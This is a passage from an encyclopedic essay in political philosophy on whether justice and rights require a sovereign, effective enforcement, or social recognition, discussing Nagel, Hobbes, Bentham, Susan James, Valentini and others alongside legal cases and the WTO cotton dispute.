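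James nonetheless goes further than Rawls in one respect, arguing that uncertainty can affect which moral principles apply as well as how to put them into practice. Two peaceful strangers with no common language might each have good but misleading evidence that the other is about to attack. If they fight, James thinks that perhaps neither has broken any principle that applied to them. He still denies that justice between people in different countries has to wait for a world sovereign.

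### Nagel's stronger claim

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel ties justice to sovereignty in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), later published in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (2015). The essay is about socio-economic justice, such as fair shares and equal opportunity, and Nagel expressly leaves aside the standards that govern war and the most basic human rights. He asks whether the huge inequalities between people in different countries can be unjust when no government rules them all.

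Nagel's first argument comes from Hobbes. He holds that all the main theories of justice require large numbers of people to coordinate their conduct over long periods. Even people who care about justice for its own sake cannot do this individually, because each needs assurance that her conduct will be part of a reliable and effective system. Nagel thinks only law can give this assurance, with a central authority to decide the rules and a central monopoly on the power to enforce them. A few rebels could destabilise anything weaker. He concludes that only such a system can be just or unjust. Without one, people who want justice can only stand ready to support just institutions if these ever become possible.

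This resembles Hobbes's thesis in Rawls, but Nagel adds two steps. First, he assumes that no sanction short of a central monopoly can give enough assurance, at least in large populations. The formula in the boat game doesn't support that assumption without the further premises about scale, anonymity and impartiality. Second, he infers that nothing is unjust without a sovereign from the claim that people cannot achieve justice without one. This does not follow, just as a disease with no cure is still a disease. Nagel notes that on what he calls the cosmopolitan view, which holds that everyone owes fairness to everyone else in the world, the absence of global justice would still be a defect.

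Nagel's second argument comes from Rawls and doesn't depend on assurance. On what Nagel calls the political conception, sovereign states do more than carry out the justice that people already owe one another. Because a state exercises power over its citizens and in their name, they share responsibility for the system they have to obey, and they owe one another a justification for its arbitrary inequalities. They do not owe this to everyone in the world. Nobody has a duty to enter such a relationship, just as nobody has to marry and have children, although people who do so take on obligations. This view is less demanding than Rawls's natural duty of justice, which requires people to help establish just arrangements where none exist.

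Nagel thinks that well-off people clearly owe help to those who face starvation or early death from preventable disease. In the figures he used, already a few years old in 2005, nearly 20 per cent of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 per cent in high-income economies had an average of 75 dollars a day. The duty to help is humanitarian and depends on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. Justice, as he uses the word, concerns how people's positions compare and what causes the differences, so there can be injustice even where nobody is hungry.

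### Replies to Nagel

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) argue that Nagel overlooks obligations that fall between humanitarian aid and full equality. They distinguish a strong version of his thesis, on which people who share no state owe one another only humanitarian concern, from a weak version, on which only egalitarian justice needs a state and other demands can arise without one. Their cases include the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization, which have no armies or police of their own but help to shape the conditions under which people trade and work. If a government can't realistically leave the trade system, its citizens can reasonably ask for more than famine relief, though less than equal incomes. They can ask the people who make the rules to take their interests into account and give reasons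 for their decisions.

In Nagel's view, such bodies are bargains between governments and do not act in the name of individual people or ask for their allegiance. This fairly describes much of what they do. But it explains at most why members of different states don't owe one another the equality that fellow citizens do. It doesn't show that the rule-makers owe only aid to the people their rules affect.

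A. J. Julius starts from the same basic assumptions as Nagel but concludes that the boundaries of justice are global, as Harry (2005) explains in *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post named after Julius's paper. Julius connects justice with the ways people co-opt one another, that is, get others to act for their purposes. States do this when they demand obedience, but it also happens across borders. A company may arrange its contracts so that a farmer abroad has little choice but to grow what it wants, on its terms. If citizens owe one another a justification because their laws direct one another's lives, it is hard to see why the farmer should get none. One difficulty for Julius is that people influence one another constantly, so he has to say which kinds of influence call for justice.

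People whom a state keeps out raise a related problem. A border guard uses force on a migrant, just as a tax inspector uses it on a citizen, and Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, objects that the migrant can ask for a justification too. Nagel answers that the state does not make its immigration laws in the migrant's name or ask him to accept them. The two cases do differ in this way, but it would be odd if a state owed people less justification because it gave them no say and forced them to obey. A conqueror could then escape the demands of justice by ruling through terror and never claiming to act for the conquered. Nagel replies that colonial powers do claim authority and expect their subjects to uphold the law, which covers most real empires but not a conqueror who makes no such claim.

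Nagel's best answer is that morality has several layers. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, traces Nagel's position to this idea and contrasts it with a monistic morality, in which one basic standard governs everything. Parents can owe their own children more than they owe other children and still accept that other children have claims on them. Similarly, citizens might owe one another economic equality and owe everyone else something different and less demanding. This makes it reasonable to think that equality is a special demand among people who share a state, and Cohen and Sabel's weak version leaves room for that. The idea of layers doesn't support the strong version, since a layered morality can easily include a layer between aid and equality.

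Nagel's thesis also does not cover the most basic rights. He thinks that rights such as bodily inviolability and freedom of religion, if they exist, apply to everyone and limit the use of power independently of any political association. On Nagel's view, a government that tortures a foreigner therefore wrongs him even if he and his torturers have never shared a sovereign.

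## The view that a right exists only where it can be enforced

Nagel claims that justice needs a sovereign, but he exempts basic rights, such as the right not to be tortured. The enforcement view holds that a person has any right, basic or not, only where there is a working means of making others respect it. A prisoner whom nobody can protect from torture therefore has no right against it. Few people accept that conclusion gladly, but defenders of the view usually start from the more appealing idea that a right should be worth something to the person who has it.

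"Enforceable" here means enforceable in practice. *Enforceability and Primary Rights* (2003), an American dissertation, uses the word in a moral sense, arguing that to have a right is to have a claim that one would be justified in pursuing even by harming someone. On that account, if Ada would be justified in wrestling Ben for the boat on the empty shore, she has a right to it, even if Ben is twice her size and sure to win. On the enforcement view, she has a right to it only if someone can get it back.

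### Hobbes and Bentham

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes people who live "without a common power to keep them all in awe". Even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so everyone has reason to distrust everyone else. Nobody owns anything, and a person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes thinks nothing these people do to each other is unjust, because there is no law without a common power and no injustice without law.

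In chapter 14 Hobbes applies this to agreements. Suppose Ada agrees to mend Ben's net this week if he repairs her boat next week. She has only his word, and Hobbes thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people fear some power that can compel them. Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the agreement void. With a sovereign over both of them, Ada no longer has good grounds for suspicion, and the agreement binds her. In chapter 15 Hobbes defines injustice as the breaking of a valid covenant, so justice also requires a power that can enforce covenants. Hobbes's view goes further than Rawls's argument about assurance, in which people who distrust one another still have duties.

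However, Hobbes's argument voids agreements only when both sides still have to perform, which is a problem for the enforcement view. If Ada has already mended the net, Ben no longer risks going first and being cheated, and Hobbes holds that he must now do his part. In Chapter 15, Hobbes replies to "the Fool", who says that breaking such a promise can be reasonable when it pays. Hobbes answers that a man who cheats the people who helped him cannot count on anyone to take him in again, and nobody survives alone. He even holds that a man who promises a robber a ransom in the state of nature has to pay it. So Ben owes Ada the repair even on the empty shore, where there is no sovereign to enforce it. Hobbes supports the enforcement view about property and about promises that neither side has begun to keep, but not about all promises.

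The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 clause by clause in "Anarchical Fallacies", written in the 1790s. The Declaration lists liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression as natural rights that no government may remove. Bentham called the idea of such rights "nonsense upon stilts". He agreed that people without a government would have excellent reasons to want secure property, but he denied that a reason for wanting a right is a right, just as "hunger is not bread". He also thought the Declaration dangerous, because every law restricts somebody's liberty, and so people who believe in an unlimited natural right to liberty have an excuse for resisting any law they dislike.

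The comparison with bread shows only that wanting the boat does not bring it back to Ada, which nobody disputes. It does not settle whether she still has a claim to the boat. Bentham gives an argument on this point in an earlier book, *A Fragment on Government* (1776), where he explains a duty as something the law will punish a person for neglecting. On this account, Ben has no duty if there is no punishment, and if he has no duty, Ada has no claim. H. L. A. Hart replied that people still have a legal obligation when they are certain to escape punishment, perhaps because they have bribed the police or fled the country. If Hart is right, the chance of punishment gives Ben a motive to return the boat, but his duty has to come from something else.

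### Geuss on human rights

The philosopher Raymond Geuss revived this kind of scepticism about human rights in *History and Illusion in Politics* (2001). According to *The Moral Reality of Human Rights* (Tasioulas 2007), Geuss holds that people have a set of rights only if an identifiable and reasonably effective mechanism exists to enforce them. Hardly any rights meet this test everywhere in the world, so Geuss concludes that the idea of a human right is confused. He calls it a kind of white magic to announce that the poor have a human right to escape poverty. Governments could one day build a system that enforced such rights for everyone, but on his view people would then have those rights only because the system had created them.

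His view has some moral force. A persecuted minority might be grateful to a visitor who told them that the violation of their rights was a scandal. But if they later overheard him telling colleagues that these rights exist whether or not anyone will ever enforce them, they might well feel that he had offered them something and then taken it back.

Tasioulas defends what he calls the standard view, on which moral reasoning settles which human rights exist, while how far governments recognise and respect them is a separate, institutional question. This view is attractive because it lets people use human rights to criticise the world as it is. If a right existed only where there was an effective mechanism to enforce it, people would have no right against torture in places where torture was routine and unpunished. On the standard view, the victims in those places do have that right, and it is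 the reason somebody should build the mechanism.

Geuss could answer that our moral beliefs already give us that reason, without any talk of rights. But someone who says only that it would be better if the persecution stopped is describing a bad state of affairs, like a drought. Saying that the minority have a right adds that the persecutors are wronging these particular people, who can complain on their own behalf. Geuss needs an argument that people can't be wronged in this way unless a mechanism of enforcement exists, and he doesn't give one by calling the opposite view magic.

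### Susan James's argument

In *Rights as Enforceable Claims* (2003), the British philosopher Susan James defends a general account of this kind. It starts from a condition that Onora O'Neill places on rights. As *Die normative Redundanz unspezifischer Rechte*, a German study of rights that leave open who owes what, explains, O'Neill asks only that a right be claimable. Its holder must be able to tell from whom she can demand the thing, but she need not be able to force him to hand it over. Susan James and Geuss both find this too weak. A reconstruction of the case for going further, with some of the reasons taken from another of her essays, runs like this:

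1. A right is more than a hope or a good cause, because its holder can claim something from someone.
2. She can claim it only if some identifiable person or body owes it to her.
3. If that person can refuse at no cost, she depends on his goodwill, just as she would if she had no right.
4. A right has to free her from this dependence, and only an effective means of enforcement can do that.
5. Where there is no such means, she may have an excellent case for being given a right, but she does not have one yet.

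The reasons for the third and fourth steps come from republican political thought, which understands freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary will. In *Rights as an Expression of Republican Freedom*, James explains that republicans ask which rights people need to live freely, and hold that political societies create those rights. The essay defends the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who in 1670 identified a person's rights with her powers to act. On his view, someone who cannot walk on the beach has no right to walk there, even if posted signs allow it.

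James's examples show how much enforcement involves. Laws against rape fail when testifying is too hard on the victim. An official who feels contempt for a claimant may be unable to take her seriously, and a frightened claimant may speak so haltingly that the official dismisses her as incompetent. Anyone who wants women or immigrants to have equal rights therefore has to change both the statutes and how officials and claimants deal with one another. The best thing about the account is that it shows why a government cannot claim to have given people rights merely by listing them.

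James accepts that rights, understood this way, vary in strength and change from day to day. She calls their instability "a statement of fact and a political challenge". This variation makes good sense for powers but is harder to accept for claim-rights, because each claim-right comes with somebody else's duty. When the court clerk has flu for a week, Ada is less likely to recover her boat, but Ben still owes it to her just as much.

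The fourth step is also open to doubt. If Ben can refuse without penalty, Ada depends on his goodwill to get the boat, but he still owes her the boat if he refuses, since he can't cancel his duty by deciding to ignore it. The argument shows that a right without enforcement often fails to protect its holder. To conclude that it is no right at all, James needs the further premise that rights exist only when they protect their holders.

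### Meckled-Garcia's objections

Meckled-Garcia (2005) calls the account "neo-positivism about rights". Legal positivists hold that social facts determine what the law is, and he reads James as extending a similar view to all rights by defining a right simply as an enforceable claim. He argues that people who adopted her definition would lose much more than rhetoric, because they could no longer say several important things they now use the word "right" to say.

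Anyone who held this view about moral rights could not deny that someone has a moral right to whatever he effectively enforces. Suppose an elder's sons take the best fish from every catch and beat anyone who objects. Because they can enforce their claim, a villager who says they have no right to her fish is mistaken. She can say only that their right is a bad one. In her essay on Spinoza, James accepts even harsher results, including that a man with the power to rape has, in Spinoza's sense, a right to do so. A community that wants to destroy this right must create powers that rule it out. James adds that people can tell good rights from bad ones by their community's standards, and beyond those by reasoning about what makes a human life go well.

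So the villager can still condemn the elder's sons, but she now uses a standard that doesn't depend on who can enforce what. That standard is what other people mean by moral rights. An enforcement theorist could avoid the problem by requiring a right to be both morally justified and enforceable, in which case the sons would have no right to the fish. The title of James's reply to Meckled-Garcia, *Rights, Moral and Enforceable* (2005), is at least consistent with this combined definition.

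Meckled-Garcia's point about violations remains a problem for the enforcement view. Ben can violate Ada's right only while she has it. If she has it only when someone can make him comply, then he violates nothing by keeping her boat on an empty shore, where no one can make him return it. An enforcement theorist can account for ordinary crime by saying that a right requires general enforcement, not success every time. If the police recover six out of ten stolen boats, owners have a right to their boats, and the thieves who keep the other four violate it. Now suppose the government orders the police to stop helping one group of owners, and none of that group's stolen boats are recovered. Most people would say that the violations had become worse, but on the enforcement view there are now none, because these owners no longer have the right.

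Meckled-Garcia also argues that a right entitles its holder to make a demand, which is different from being able to enforce it. When Ada asks for her boat on Sunday, she expects Ben to hand it over because it is hers. A robber can enforce his demands, but he has no standing to make them. James's essay on Spinoza suggests an answer, that powers can take the form of claims matched by obligations once a community has developed shared standards. That would explain Ada's standing, but her standing would then come from the shared standards, which a village can have even if no one is able to compel Ben.

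### Who enforces rights against the enforcer

Suppose the police impound Ada's boat for no good reason. On the enforcement view, she has a right to get it back from them only if somebody, perhaps a court, can make them return it. If the judge sides with the police out of spite, she has a right to a fair hearing only if somebody can correct the judge, and the same applies to that person. Because a society has a limited number of officials, the chain either ends with somebody whom nobody can compel or loops back, so that some officials supervise the people who supervise them.

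This regress doesn't affect Ada's claim against Ben, because the enforcement view requires only that the police will in fact help her, not that she has a further right to their help. The regress is a problem for rights against the final enforcer, since no one else can enforce them. Hobbes accepts that subjects have no such rights. He argues in chapter 18 that they have authorised everything the sovereign does, so the sovereign may act wickedly but can never do them an injustice. Someone who believes in constitutional rights against the government cannot accept this conclusion.

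A modern enforcement theorist will therefore prefer the loop, in which legislators fund the courts, judges strike down statutes, police officers carry out judgments, and voters dismiss legislators. Each can put pressure on some of the others, and this works as long as most of them expect the rest to do their part. If they all neglected a citizen's rights at once, nobody would be left to stop them. Spinoza is frank about this in his version of the view. James quotes his remark that a magistrate has right over the citizens only to the extent that his power exceeds theirs, and much of a magistrate's power consists in other people's willingness to obey him.

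Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, takes an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Sager. The justices of the United States Supreme Court, whose rulings all lower courts have to follow, must themselves decide cases according to law, but they face no sanction if their opinions depart from it. Congress can remove a justice by impeachment but hardly ever does, and this remote possibility is presumably not why the justices have to follow the law. If they do have such a duty, at least one legal duty has no working means of enforcement.

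### Legal rights that nobody can enforce

Someone might reject the enforcement view for moral rights but keep it for legal ones. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein come close to this in *The Cost of Rights* (1999). They count an interest as a legal right only when an effective legal system uses public resources to defend it. This applies to property rights as much as welfare rights, since owners rely on taxpayer-funded courts, police, land registries and fire brigades. In their view, moral rights without legal force are aspirations that may bind a person's conscience but do not bind officials.

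They are right that legal protection always costs money and that governments have to ration it. If Ada's boat is worth 300 dollars and hearing her case costs the public 500, it may be reasonable to ask her to use a cheaper procedure, or even to turn her away. But it would be strange to conclude that Ben owes her nothing. The American philosopher Henry Shue connected rights with public protection without making this mistake. As Andrew Cohen explains in *Must Rights Impose Enforceable Positive Duties*, Shue thought that the point of a right is for people to actually enjoy some good, which they can do only with social guarantees against the standard threats. For Shue, the right justifies people in demanding these guarantees, so they must have the right before anyone has paid for the guarantees.

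Lawyers also often treat a right as the reason for its remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal rights, American law treats battery as a wrong to the victim and lets her sue, without ever mentioning a right against battery. Lawyers infer from this that she has a right, and that its violation justifies the remedy. If her right were only the remedy, it could not justify the remedy.

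Old debts are a good test of this view because the right can outlast the remedy. In England, a creditor generally has six years to sue for an ordinary contractual debt. After that he can't win in court if the debtor objects, but the debt still exists. A debtor who pays after the six years can't demand the money back on the ground that he owed nothing. In many American states, if he makes a new written promise to pay, the creditor can sue again, even though the debtor gets nothing in return for the promise. English law treats goods differently. If Ben wrongfully keeps Ada's boat without stealing it, after six years she loses both her ownership and her power to sue. English lawyers thus distinguish between losing a remedy and losing a right, but on a strict enforcement view the creditor and Ada are in the same position.

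Enforcement theorists could reply that the creditor's right still has some force after his time to sue has run out, since he may keep the money if he gets it. They could also draw on Frydrych, who argues that people can also enforce legal rights privately and socially, for instance by asserting them to the other party. The creditor may still do this, but it is a weak means of enforcement because the debtor can safely ignore him.

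Governments also owe people things that no court will make them hand over. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Until Congress set up the Court of Claims in 1855, a merchant whom the federal government refused to pay generally had to petition Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the doctrine a Hobbesian justification in 1907, writing that "there can be no legal right as against the authority that makes the law". But in *United States v. Babcock* (1919), the Supreme Court stated that when the United States creates rights against itself, it need not provide a remedy in the courts. This view explains the merchant's petition better, because he was asking for money that the government owed him, and a congressman could check whether it did.

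*DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) shows how far American judges separate a right from the state's duty to protect it. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received repeated reports of abuse, and one had recorded his injuries on her visits. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county had not violated the Constitution. The majority held that the Due Process Clause, which forbids states to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law, limits what officials may do but does not generally oblige them to protect people from one another.

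Jessica Gonzales, the plaintiff in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), had a court order restraining her estranged husband. He took their three daughters, and over several hours she repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to find him. They did nothing. Early the next morning he opened fire at the police station, and the officers shot him dead and found the girls' bodies in his truck. A Colorado statute directed officers in mandatory terms to enforce such orders, but the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Gonzales had no entitlement to enforcement that the Due Process Clause protected. In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had violated her rights and those of her daughters, but the commission cannot compel the American government to act on its findings.

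Neither ruling changed the legal duties of the two fathers. Joshua's father had a legal duty not to beat him, and a criminal court convicted him of child abuse. The order required Gonzales's husband to stay away whether or not the police enforced it. So Joshua could have a legal right against his father without having a constitutional right to the county's protection. The cases rule out the idea that a person has a legal right against someone only if she can insist that officials protect it. They do not rule out the weaker idea that a legal right requires some enforcement, since the state did punish Joshua's father and could have arrested Gonzales's husband that night.

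Kramer thinks enforcement is important to law, but he doesn't make every right depend on it. In earlier work he distinguished genuine legal rights from nominal ones, which appear in the law but which officials do nothing to make effective. In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* he allows that some legal duties may be wholly unenforceable. He also thinks that a legal system could last only briefly if it didn't give effect to its basic duties, such as those against serious violence, but this is a condition on the system as a whole rather than on each duty.

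Theories of rights disagree about whether a right must be enforceable. According to *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, interest theorists, including Kramer and Raz, hold that a legal right can lack legal enforcement. A will theorist who regards the power to sue as an essential part of control must say that a creditor loses his right once the time limit for suing has passed. Sumner could say that the creditor keeps the right, because he can still forgive the debt.

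### Law among people who need no forcing

Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels, who always want to do right. They would not need police, but they might still need legislators to coordinate their actions and judges to settle honest disagreements. If so, a legal system could exist without coercion, and its members would have legal rights that nobody enforces.

Raz's argument relies on his own theory of law, so Hughes looks for an argument that his opponents can also accept. He proposes three conditions that together are enough for a legal system to exist. First, legislative and judicial bodies make rules and decisions about matters that every effective government regulates. Second, these rules and decisions morally bind everyone in a territory. Third, they bind people partly because those bodies made them. An inheritance law can meet the third condition because it changes who may take a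 dead person's property, whereas a safety guideline about ladders only describes a danger that already existed.

Hughes then imagines people who are committed to treating one another justly, reason well about morality and never act from weakness of will. A deliberative body publishes a code of property and revises it when people object. Most people follow the code because everyone needs one set of rules about who may use what. Someone who prefers a different code because it would give him more land isn't justified in ignoring the accepted one, since a system that let everyone opt out for their own advantage would bind nobody. The code therefore changes what people owe one another, whether or not they like it. Hughes concludes that these people have property law, though nobody uses or threatens force.

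If Ada and Ben lived there, they could still disagree in good faith about the cracked hull. A judge might rule that Ben owes a repair, and he would carry it out. Ada would have a legal right to the repair, although no one could have forced Ben to make it. An enforcement theorist might say that Ben's good character is a means of securing her right. But if "enforcement" includes anything that makes people likely to comply, the enforcement view becomes the claim that people have rights only where others generally respect them, and it no longer requires police or armies.

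Critics doubt that Hughes's imaginary society has much to do with law. Hughes cites Ronald Dworkin's view that the most basic point of law is to guide and constrain the government's use of coercive power. On that view, law would have no purpose among such good people. Kenneth Himma argues in *Coercion and the Nature of Law* (2020) that a legal system must authorise coercive sanctions for breaking at least some of its rules. Frederick Schauer makes a more modest case in *The Force of Law* (2015). He accepts that law without coercion is possible but thinks that philosophers learn little from it. Most birds fly, and an account of birds that left out flight because penguins cannot fly would miss a good deal. Schauer argues that philosophers overestimate how often people in real societies obey the law simply because it is the law, and that coercion therefore explains much of what law achieves.

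Schauer is probably right about real legal systems, and he gives a good reason to study police as well as judges. His argument doesn't support the enforcement view of rights, though, because a feature typical of law need not be present in every case. If Himma's thesis is true, Hughes's people have something other than law. But the thesis requires sanctions for only some rules, so a system that met it could still contain rights that nobody can enforce.

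Hughes also concludes that in ordinary societies, where some people will break the law, a government has to ask whether enforcing a particular law is worth the risk, because any system of coercion will sometimes injure innocent people. It also has to ask whether people would comply without enforcement. Enforcing a law can be unjustified even when the government is entitled to make it. For example, a town might reasonably require people to return library books but refuse to send bailiffs to collect them.

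### Outcasting

International law is an obvious difficulty for the view that rights need police, because states claim treaty rights against one another and there is no world police force to secure them. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro reply in their article "Outcasting" (2011) that international law does have enforcement, but people overlook it because they expect it to look like a modern state's. They argue that enforcement need not involve physical force or be carried out by the legal system's own officials. A community can instead enforce its rules by "outcasting", which means denying those who break them the benefits of cooperation and membership. Their examples include medieval Iceland and excommunication by the medieval Church. Ben's neighbours do something similar when they stop lending to him.

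When a member refuses to comply with a ruling, the World Trade Organization relies on outcasting. It can authorise the injured member to withdraw some of the trade benefits it owes the offending member, but it cannot seize goods or collect fines.

Brazil used this procedure against American cotton subsidies. It complained in 2002 that the payments encouraged American farmers to grow too much cotton, which pushed down the world price. By 2005 the organisation's panel and its appeal body had found several of the subsidies unlawful. The United States changed some of them but not enough, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate. In 2010 Brazil announced measures worth about 829 million dollars, including higher tariffs on some American goods and the suspension of some American patents and copyrights. Before any of these took effect, the United States agreed to pay about 147 million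 dollars a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The two countries settled in 2014, when the United States paid a further 300 million dollars.

No one used force, and the threat of exclusion got Brazil a good deal of money. But the United States was slow to do what the rulings required. It went on subsidising cotton for years and in effect paid Brazil for permission. The threat worked because American exporters wanted to sell to Brazil. A poor West African country that exports cotton and buys little from the United States could win the same ruling and have almost nothing to withhold. On the enforcement view, that country would have a weaker right than Brazil, or perhaps none, under the same treaty and against the same subsidies.

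## The view that rights need social recognition but not a state

On the recognition view, the West African cotton exporter has the same treaty right as Brazil because the members of the World Trade Organization acknowledge both countries' rights in the same rules. The exporter's power to retaliate doesn't affect that right. Ada likewise has a right to her boat in a village that has a custom about borrowing but no court. But if nobody on the empty shore has ever accepted a rule about other people's things, she has no right to the boat there, even if she badly needs it.

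### What counts as recognition

The view goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hill Green (1836–1882), whose lectures were published after his death. In *Lectures on the Principles of Political Obligation*, Green (1911) rejects the idea that people hold rights in a state of nature and then bring them into society. He defines a right as a power to act that other members of a society recognise as contributing to a good they share. According to *Rights in Green's political theory*, he thought people are entitled to rights because rights enable them to act as moral agents and so contribute to this common good. Hann examines a further condition, that people must recognise one another as equal and alike. None of these conditions requires a state, and Green thought that families and communities had rights before states existed.

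Green's best-known statement of the view is that "rights are made by recognition. There is no right but thinking makes it so". Most philosophers reject this, since it seems that people can overlook a right that exists. *Green's Rights Recognition Thesis and Moral Internalism* defends Green by connecting his claim with moral internalism, roughly the view that nobody can have a duty without some motive or reason of his own to act on it. If Ada's right comes with a duty for Ben, and Ben's duty depends on what he can appreciate, then her right depends on it too. The implications depend on what "can appreciate" means. If Ben has to actually accept the duty, he can end Ada's right by refusing to accept it. If it is enough that he would accept it after thinking clearly, she has the right even if he never thinks about it, and actual recognition isn't needed.

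The American philosopher Rex Martin reads Green as holding that a right requires both an authoritative acknowledgement within a society that some way of acting or being treated is desirable or permissible, and steps to promote and maintain it. Martin developed a similar theory of his own in *A System of Rights* (1993), which focuses on the civil rights of citizens in a democracy.

In *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987), Wayne Sumner argues that a right depends on a rule that some group accepts. He holds that a moral right is a conventional right that is morally justified by its good consequences. Sumner points out that Ada can release Ben from his duty without a court, but on his theory she does need an accepted rule that makes the boat hers to give away.

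In *Rights, Race, and Recognition* (2009), the American philosopher Derrick Darby argues that all rights, including moral rights, are products of social recognition. He told Marshall in the interview *Keeping it real: the colour of mind* that he had adopted Martin's idea, with qualifications. On his view, for a right to exist, a society has to prescribe, maintain and enforce a way of acting or being treated. Anything that people can treat in this way can hold rights, so Darby includes trees, works of art and his French mastiff. An artificial agent would presumably qualify too.

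In *There are no natural rights*, Laura Valentini (2017) argues that a right requires an accepted norm that lets the right-holder demand compliance. Some accepted norms tell people what to do without giving anyone a right. In many countries, for example, diners ought to tip for good service, but a waiter has no right to the tip. Property norms are different because they let the owner demand compliance.

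These differences affect what the writers should say about Ada in the village that has a custom but no elder.

| | What has to exist | Ada's right in the village without an elder |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A power that members of society recognise as serving a common good | Yes, if the villagers see lending as good for them all |
| Martin | An authoritative acknowledgement, with steps to maintain it | Doubtful, because nobody speaks for the village |
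| Sumner | An accepted rule that good consequences justify | Yes, if the village is better off with the custom |
| Darby | Treatment that a community prescribes, maintains and enforces | Yes, if the neighbours do something about people who keep what they borrow |
| Valentini | A morally acceptable norm that gives Ada the standing to demand the boat | Yes, if the custom lets her demand it back |

Darby is the closest of the five to the enforcement view, although gossip and shunning may be enough enforcement for him. If the villagers all accepted the custom but did nothing when someone broke it, Ada could have a right on Valentini's account but not on Darby's.

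### Valentini's argument against natural rights

Valentini gives the most explicit argument for the view. In outline:

1. A person with a right has the standing to demand that someone else do his duty. Demanding includes insisting, threatening sanctions and, as a last resort, using force.
2. People's weighty interests, for instance in life, bodily integrity and basic needs, put others under duties whether or not any social norm exists. These are natural duties.
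3. An interest, however weighty, does not give its holder the standing to demand anything.
4. People get this standing from positive norms. A positive norm exists when enough people in some setting accept a requirement as a guide to conduct, and this is common knowledge among them.
5. A positive norm can give people moral rights only if it is consistent with natural duties. Others then have to respect it because they have to respect the permissible commitments of the people who support it.
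6. No other source of this standing is needed to explain our considered moral judgements.
7. So there are natural duties but no natural rights.

Valentini is concerned with moral enforceability, meaning whether Ada is morally permitted to press Ben to return the boat, whatever her chances of success.

She supports the third step with a story about two flatmates. Anna and Becky have lived together for over a year and share the housework under a fair set of rules. Tonight Anna should wash the dishes, but she is weak and feverish. Becky has nothing better to do and thinks she ought to wash them instead. As Becky heads for the kitchen, Anna orders her to wash them. Becky is taken aback and wonders who Anna thinks she is.

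Valentini thinks Becky is right on both points. Becky has a duty to help, since Anna needs rest and helping would take Becky almost no effort. But Anna has no standing to order her to help, and adding "please" would not change that if Anna were plainly still giving an order. If anyone can make a demand, it is Becky, because the rules they agreed on give her a right that Anna do the dishes, although it would be wrong for her to insist tonight. Anna's interest in resting therefore gives Becky a duty to help without giving Anna a right to that help, whereas Becky's right comes from a norm.

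The story shows that some interests ground duties without grounding rights. To show that no interest ever grounds a right, Valentini adds an argument about weight. Saving a drowning child is a far weightier duty than washing up, but both duties arise in the same way, from somebody's need. A greater need obviously produces a stronger duty, but she doesn't see why it should also produce something of a different kind, the standing to demand. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that important interests automatically become rights. Still, if the child demanded to be rescued, nobody on the bank would question her standing to do so.

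Anna's demand is also a demand for help, so the story doesn't test rights against interference, which are the only natural rights many believers in natural rights accept. Suppose Becky starts hitting Anna, in a flat whose rules don't mention hitting. Anna would surely be entitled to demand that she stop. Valentini replies that we live among norms that already give people a right against assault, so we tend to "see" the right even when we imagine a place without such norms. She may be right, but we also live among norms that treat a flatmate's help as a favour, which could equally explain why Anna's order sounds out of place. If existing norms make one of these intuitions unreliable, they make the other unreliable too.

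Valentini finds further support in the many moral traditions, including Islamic, African, Chinese and Indian ones, that are expressed more in terms of duties than of individual rights. She is cautious about this evidence because such ideas are difficult to translate. Her caution is justified, since a code under which a ruler owes his subjects protection already contains something very like a claim, even if its language has no word for one.

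The recognition view is most convincing about property. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force* (2024), which summarises her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), Valentini imagines a camper who leaves her pots outside her tent for the day. A stranger cooks lunch in one of them, washes it and puts it back. He has done no damage, but he seems to have wronged her by not asking. Valentini thinks a norm about property best explains this. Similarly, if Ben took Ada's boat out one night and returned it dry before dawn, the village custom would explain why she could object. If nobody there had ever heard of owning a boat, it would be hard to say what her complaint was.

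The book also develops the fifth step. People have an obligation to respect one another's commitments, and a norm consists partly of shared commitments. The obligation holds only if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome, and other considerations can still outweigh it. In *Must I Honor Your Convictions*, Nieswandt worries that the way the view handles burdens leaves it empty. The condition about burdens is also a problem for rights. If returning the boat would be a great burden on Ben, Ada's right to it might lapse, but people usually expect a right to hold even when respecting it is a burden on someone else.

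### How much of the dispute is about words

In the same book, Valentini distinguishes two senses of "rights". Rights as inviolability are forms of treatment that others owe to human beings, and she accepts that these can exist without any social norm. Rights as control are powers over other people's conduct, such as the power to permit or forbid something, and only these presuppose norms. Many people who believe in natural rights mean the first kind, so they could accept the book's argument and keep their belief. Valentini had already acknowledged in 2017 that her argument did not challenge someone who used "a right" to mean a duty that arises from a person's moral status.

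In her 2023 article on claim-rights, Valentini explains why philosophers slide between such meanings. She argues that no single definition can both pick out one distinctive moral position and fit the ordinary ways people talk about rights. She compares "claim-right" to "spife", an invented word for anything that either scoops liquid food or cuts solid food. Someone who asks for a spife may want a spoon and get a knife. Talk of claim-rights always relates to empowerment, meaning control over other people's duties, but it can refer either to the reasons for empowering someone or to the power someone already has.

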